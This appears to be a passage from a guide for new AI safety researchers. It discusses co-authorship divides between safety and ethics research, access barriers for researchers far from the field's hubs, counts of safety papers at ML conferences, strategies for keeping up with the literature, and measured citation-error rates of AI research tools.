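None of these experiments took place in AI safety, but papers show who in the field already works together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers 12 machine-learning, language-processing and specialist conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from a total of 102,329. The safety keywords concern topics such as loss of control and reward hacking, while the ethics side covers fairness, accountability and harms that AI already causes.

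Some ethics researchers believe that concern about human extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Researchers on the other side often complain that the recommendations from ethics research are too vague for engineers to use. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation they found stems from these disagreements.

One study of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. It classed authors as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed. A single keyword from the other camp's list was enough to make an author mixed, and 51% of authors were.

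The 83.1% appears to exclude those mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Collaborations within a camp are then 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure without counting anyone outside the two camps.

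Specialists in one subject therefore seldom write with specialists in the other. If they had paired up at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one camp. But the 83.1% figure does not cover the half of the network that has published on both subjects. The 51% should encourage a newcomer who has worked on fairness more than the 83.1% discourages them, although the keyword rule makes it easy for a researcher to count as mixed.

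The gap is smaller by another measure. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five co-authorships linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

They also argue that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the share was still 52.9% with shuffled camp labels, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else.

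The data leave out many of the people who most need contacts. The network excludes authors with only one paper, who were 78% of the total, and the study doesn't cover preprints or forum posts. It also doesn't compare researchers in different cities, so it can't show whether people outside Berkeley and London find it harder to join in.

### People outside Berkeley and London

Hiring through personal contacts favours people who live where the field's members meet. A student in Nairobi may be as good as one in Berkeley but can't drop in on a talk there, and may not get a visa for a conference. In the Harvard data, working in the same hospital was associated with a rise in joint applications about three times as large as the effect of sharing a room for an evening. Researchers were not randomly assigned to hospitals, so part of that difference may reflect shared interests or older friendships.

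Hiring through acquaintances may also narrow the range of opinion in the field. Researchers tend to recommend people whose questions they find interesting. If a few offices supply most of the referees, an approach unpopular there could become rare in the field without anyone deciding to exclude it. This is plausible, but researchers can't test it with co-authorship counts, which don't show who applied for jobs or what applicants believed.

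The main reply is that references provide information that is hard to get otherwise. Someone who has supervised a candidate for three months knows things a CV doesn't show, such as whether the candidate noticed their own errors and what they did when an experiment failed.

The MATS records support this reply only modestly, but that analysis covered where the referees worked, not what they wrote. A referee's detailed account of someone's research could be much more informative than where the referee works.

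The reply justifies asking for references, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about who can get one. The better remedies let more people work with a potential referee. Remote programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp do this most directly, but they can't reproduce the chance conversations of a shared office, and they still need mentors with spare time.

Blinded review is cheaper but achieves less. Harvard told applicants for the imaging grants to remove their names and institutions, and York hides names when its staff read expressions of interest. This can stop a reviewer from favouring a friend or a famous university. In a small field, though, reviewers may recognise a project from its subject. Hiding names also doesn't help someone who has never had the chance to do research, and an employer has to learn who the candidate is before making an offer.

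Roytburg and Miller suggest addressing the division between subjects with workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. These would bring in people with different views, but not necessarily from different places.

Travel grants help researchers overcome distance, and the best evidence for them comes from the cancelled conference. The collaborations that disappeared were mostly between institutions. Campos and colleagues also found that conferences made a researcher's co-authors less likely to have worked with one another. Paying for isolated researchers to attend could widen the field's networks as well as help the individuals, though it would do less if the meeting admitted only people the organisers already knew.

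No comparable study has tested travel grants in AI safety, but a fund could run one modeled on the economists' workshop. If it had more eligible applicants than grants, it could choose recipients by lottery, then compare how many winners and losers later wrote a paper with someone at another institution.

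## How researchers keep up with the literature: paper counts and ways of filtering

A researcher who can't travel to a conference can still read its papers, but there are now far too many to read in full. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025.

### Counting the papers

These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 on.

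| Year | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

The share has grown about 25-fold since 2019, but that comparison starts from only nine papers. Measured from 2020, it has grown about 12-fold.

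The model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The compilers revised their instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look for mistakes, but they do not report an error rate against human judgements. Even a low error rate would matter because safety papers are rare. If the model misclassified 1% of the roughly 53,000 other papers as AI safety, more than 500 of the 2,328 safety papers it counted would be errors.

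The compilers admit that the boundary with neighbouring subjects is unclear. Interpretability, the largest subject with 657 papers, is close to ordinary research on explaining a model's outputs. Another 298 papers are about adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them), which some readers would call security research. Excluding these two subjects would reduce the total by 41%.

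A broader definition gives a much higher total. ETO's *AI safety*, from a research group at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 in the conference count for the same years. Part of the gap exists because ETO covers many more publications. It also includes any research directly related to making AI systems do their intended job with few side effects, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*. The conference count is closer to long-term AI risk, but its compilers did not rate papers' relevance to it, partly because they found language models bad at judging this.

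The number of safety papers at conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the field's technical staff was growing by about a fifth a year. Much of the growth in papers came from researchers outside the safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the compilers could retrieve in full, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. Some of the rest may be work that would not have been labelled as safety research a few years ago.

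The 999 papers from 2026, which don't yet include those from NeurIPS, come to about 19 a week over a full year. Reading them at half an hour each would take nearly ten hours a week. At two hours each, which is still fast for a technical paper, it would take 38 hours a week, the equivalent of a full-time job. Skimming the abstracts at two minutes each would take less than 40 minutes a week, so one person can know roughly what all the papers are about but read only a few of them.

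### What conference counts leave out

The conference count excludes workshop papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), forum posts and company reports. Its compilers say a large part of safety work appears in these forms. Nobody has measured how much, but other collections give a rough idea. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Even if it includes every safety paper from the three conferences, about 1,600 of its entries must come from elsewhere, and it has very few forum posts.

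Some subjects are almost absent from the conferences. The count includes only nine papers on control, although several AI companies, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute work on it. There are 26 papers on policy and governance and eight on strategy and forecasting, so a governance researcher who read only conference papers would miss most of the subject.

Companies also publish system cards, long documents that describe a new model and the tests it went through. OpenAI's run to about 60 pages and now contain much of its public safety work, according to Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

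Quality checks differ between these forms. Conference papers go through peer review. Moderators screen submissions to arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, but do not peer-review them. Readers may comment on a forum post, and sometimes they know the subject better than a peer reviewer would. A company decides for itself what to put in a system card.

Invented references give a rough measure of how carefully anyone checks papers, because a reference either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references and estimated how many more were untraceable than before language models came into use. They estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past the moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. Journals seem to catch an even smaller share, since 85.3% of the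 invented references in the biology preprints they traced to publication remained in the published versions.

Peer review at conferences also misses invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. These figures measure only care with references, and a false reference does not make an experiment wrong. But they suggest that readers should not assume a reviewer has checked the details.

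### Ways of choosing what to read

Most researchers start by following a few authors and groups. This takes little time and works well in a small area such as control, where a few teams do most of the work, but less well in interpretability. Someone who followed every organisation on the compilers' list would have missed about five in six of the 2026 conference papers, or slightly fewer, since the compilers think they overlooked about a tenth of the links.

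Researchers may not lose much by missing these papers. The person who built the Claude database judged that most of its papers were not substantive and that their authors were mainly building academic careers. This was a first impression, as the builder was a former trader about a month into the field. *You should go to ML conferences* is more positive. Its writer guesses that conferences have two to three times as much safety work on present-day systems as people find by other means, though with more noise than on LessWrong.

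Citation alerts help researchers find work by people they don't know. A researcher picks a paper, and a service such as Google Scholar emails them when a new paper cites it. Many of the citing papers can be irrelevant, as the Claude database shows. Its builder started from about 350 safety papers and collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, but Claude confidently classified only about 3,000 of those as safety papers. An alert for a single famous paper would probably bring in an even larger share of irrelevant work. An alert for a paper on the exact method a researcher uses should bring in fewer but more useful results. Alerts also miss most forum posts, and they repeat any bias in the choice of starting papers.

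Newsletters add someone else's judgement. The best known was the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in 2018 while a doctoral student at Berkeley. He summarised new papers and posts and added his own opinion, so subscribers could follow most of the field from one email. It stopped in 2022, and no single publication seems to have replaced it. Several people, including Johannes Gasteiger and Zvi Mowshowitz, publish regular selections of links, and Arb Research used these two as sources for its yearly review. Subscribers who rely on a newsletter all miss the papers its writer overlooks, and they may adopt the writer's opinions without reading the papers.

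The yearly review gives a newcomer a better overview of the field than any newsletter can. The 2025 edition sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas and lists each agenda's aims, critics and some of the people working on it. The 2024 edition had about 300 links. Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, so most of the increase must come from a more thorough search. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of them. They left out policy and misuse, and their coverage ends in November 2025, so by October 2026 it is ten months old.

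The review also contained errors that look like they came from a language model. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does safety research, pointed out that the three papers listed under its name had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The only critique listed in the section did not exist, and its web address was a placeholder. This happened even though the reviewers had asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. The reviewers wrote the text themselves and used language models for tasks such as sorting links. A newcomer should use the review to find papers, then take the citation details from each paper's first page.

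Reviews by larger expert groups are updated less often and cover more topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence on the risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts open research problems under headings such as risk assessment and building trustworthy systems. These reviews are useful for seeing where a project fits, but not for following new results.

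If each of six members of a reading group reads one paper closely and explains it to the rest, everyone learns about six papers in the time it takes to read one and attend the meetings. But each member learns about five of the six second-hand, and a presenter who has misunderstood the method may pass on the mistake unless someone else has read that part. Groups also tend to pick papers that everyone has heard of. A group is most useful when at least two people have read the paper and one of them has to argue that its main claim is wrong.

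### Reading in passes, and repeating the work

Reading a paper in several passes lets a researcher stop early. The first pass takes about five minutes and covers the abstract, figures and conclusion, so that the researcher can state the main claim in a sentence and decide whether it matters to their own work. The second takes about an hour and covers the method, the data and the comparison that supports the claim. On the third, the researcher works out how they would have done the study and looks for other explanations of the result.

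Some faults don't show up in any of the three passes. A second pass over the paper the Warsaw student checked would show that all the test questions came from one subject, but she found the problem with answer length only by working with the data.

Replication is therefore the most reliable check, but also the slowest. Daniel Ziegler spent two to ten full days on each algorithm when he was preparing for OpenAI. At that pace, someone with five hours a week for reading would spend all of that time on a single paper for three to 16 weeks. Many experiments on the largest models are also impossible to repeat outside the company that ran them. It makes sense to replicate only the papers that one's own project depends on, and often only their central experiment.

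### What AI tools get wrong

AI tools can now search for papers, summarise them and write reference lists. The published tests of these tools mostly used models from 2025, and newer versions have since come out, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. The kinds of error the tests found are a better guide to what researchers need to check.

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked for all the papers on a topic from a particular month, the tools missed more than 60% of them. Specialised systems can search much better. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes one that reads a whole paper, writes its own search terms and follows citations from the results. It found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as a plain keyword search. However, researchers usually score such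 systems against the reference lists of published papers, and the same study found that people often cite work on other topics, so it is uncertain what counts as "relevant" in these scores.

Answers are much more likely to contain errors when a request covers more papers. Wu and colleagues supplied exact titles and asked for the reference details. The share of answers with an error or omission rose from 2–9% with three titles to 48–98% with ten. Part of the increase arises because one bad entry makes the whole answer count as a failure, and a longer list has more entries that could be wrong. But Gemini's error rate per entry also rose, from about 1% to about 6% if errors were independent. GPT-5 often returned incomplete lists or refused, while Gemini tended to make up the missing details, which is worse because the user may not notice.

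*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested the references that three models with web search produced for 931 papers. The models got 83.6% of individual details right, but only 50.9% of references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which is a problem for anyone using these models to keep up with new work.

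Tools that write long reports with links invent some of those links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* and found that 3–13% of the web addresses the systems cited were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers count these as invented, though some may be real pages that the archive never saved.

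They conclude that "deep research" agents, which search in many steps, invent 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. But the test included only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than any of OpenAI's simpler search models in the test. The choice of product seems to matter more than whether it searches once or in many steps.

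Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 50–90% of medical answers were not fully supported by their sources, even with web search.

Tools are more reliable when they are given the relevant text. *PaperAsk* tested how well models judged whether papers supported given claims. With three papers per request, the models made at least one mistake in 12–18% of requests when they had to open web links, but in only 1–3% when they received the full text directly. A careful user will therefore upload one paper at a time and ask about a particular claim.

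Systems built for scientific questions do even better. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers before it answers, cited sources as accurately as human experts, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). In the same research, GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations. The 16 scientists who compared answers preferred OpenScholar's to an expert's 51% of the time, though the answers they preferred were not necessarily correct. A collection of scientific papers leaves out most forum posts and system cards.

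The user still has to check that each source exists, that its authors and date are right, and that the passage supports the claim. Free software such as the tool in *CheckIfExist* (2026) helps with the first check, but a warning does not prove that a source is invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspect references in computing education papers and, after a cautious manual check, confirmed only 30 as invented.

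A tool's omissions are much harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references credited authors who had published 68.8% more papers than those credited in comparable real ones. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. A student who relies on AI suggestions may therefore end up with the same famous names as one who follows a few well-known researchers. Citation alerts on obscure papers partly correct for this.

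### Five hours a week

A first-year researcher with five hours a week for reading could divide them as follows, assuming an abstract takes two minutes, a first pass five minutes and a second pass an hour.

| Task | Time per week | Amount per week | Over 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim alerts and one newsletter | 30 minutes | 15 abstracts | 720 abstracts |
| First pass | 30 minutes | 6 papers | 288 papers |
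| Second pass | 1 hour | 1 paper | 48 papers |
| Third pass or replication | 2 hours | Part of 1 paper | 96 hours |
| Reading group | 1 hour | 1 discussion | 48 discussions |

Ninety-six hours is enough for one to six replications at Ziegler's pace. The group can discuss the paper from that week's second pass. Someone without a group could spend the hour writing a one-page criticism to send to a colleague or post on a forum, where it may also help them meet people. Once a year, the researcher could spend a whole week's hours on the yearly review, reading the entry for their own agenda and a few neighbouring ones.

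Even if all 48 papers a researcher reads properly under this routine came from the 999 conference papers of 2026, they would make up less than 5% of that total, and the researcher would know 711 of the others from the abstract at most. The total also excludes preprints, posts and company reports. A 60-page system card takes two hours at two minutes a page, so reading one in full uses up the week's time for close work. Most people are better off reading only the tests relevant to their project and searching the rest for particular terms.

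How a researcher divides the time matters more than the exact minutes. Without a fixed limit, skimming tends to take up more and more time, because there is always another abstract and each one takes little effort. A researcher who spent all five hours on abstracts could read 150 a week and still not know whether any of the results were true.

### Breadth or depth first

Newcomers benefit from reading widely at first. Someone who has read only interpretability papers can't know whether they would rather work on control, and may spend months on a question that another group has already answered. Wide reading also suits aspiring Connectors, who need to know several lines of work before they can link them.

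Once a newcomer has a project, there is a stronger case for reading a few papers closely than for skimming many. Close reading and replication teach how results go wrong, which abstracts almost never cover. They also produce work that other researchers can judge, as the Warsaw student's replication did. Those researchers can learn much more about the newcomer from such work than from a summary of 50 papers.

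For now, AI tools strengthen the case for reading a few papers in depth. A tool that finds only part of the literature can still save time when the aim is a rough overview, because missing a paper does little harm. Relying on the same tool is risky for the few papers a project depends on, since one misread result could waste months. A newcomer might reasonably spend the first month or two mostly on breadth, using the yearly review and a tool's suggestions, then switch to the table's division once they choose a question, and return to wide reading when the project ends or stalls. Nobody has tested this order against any other, and someone who joins a fellowship where the mentor assigns the project may have to start with depth.
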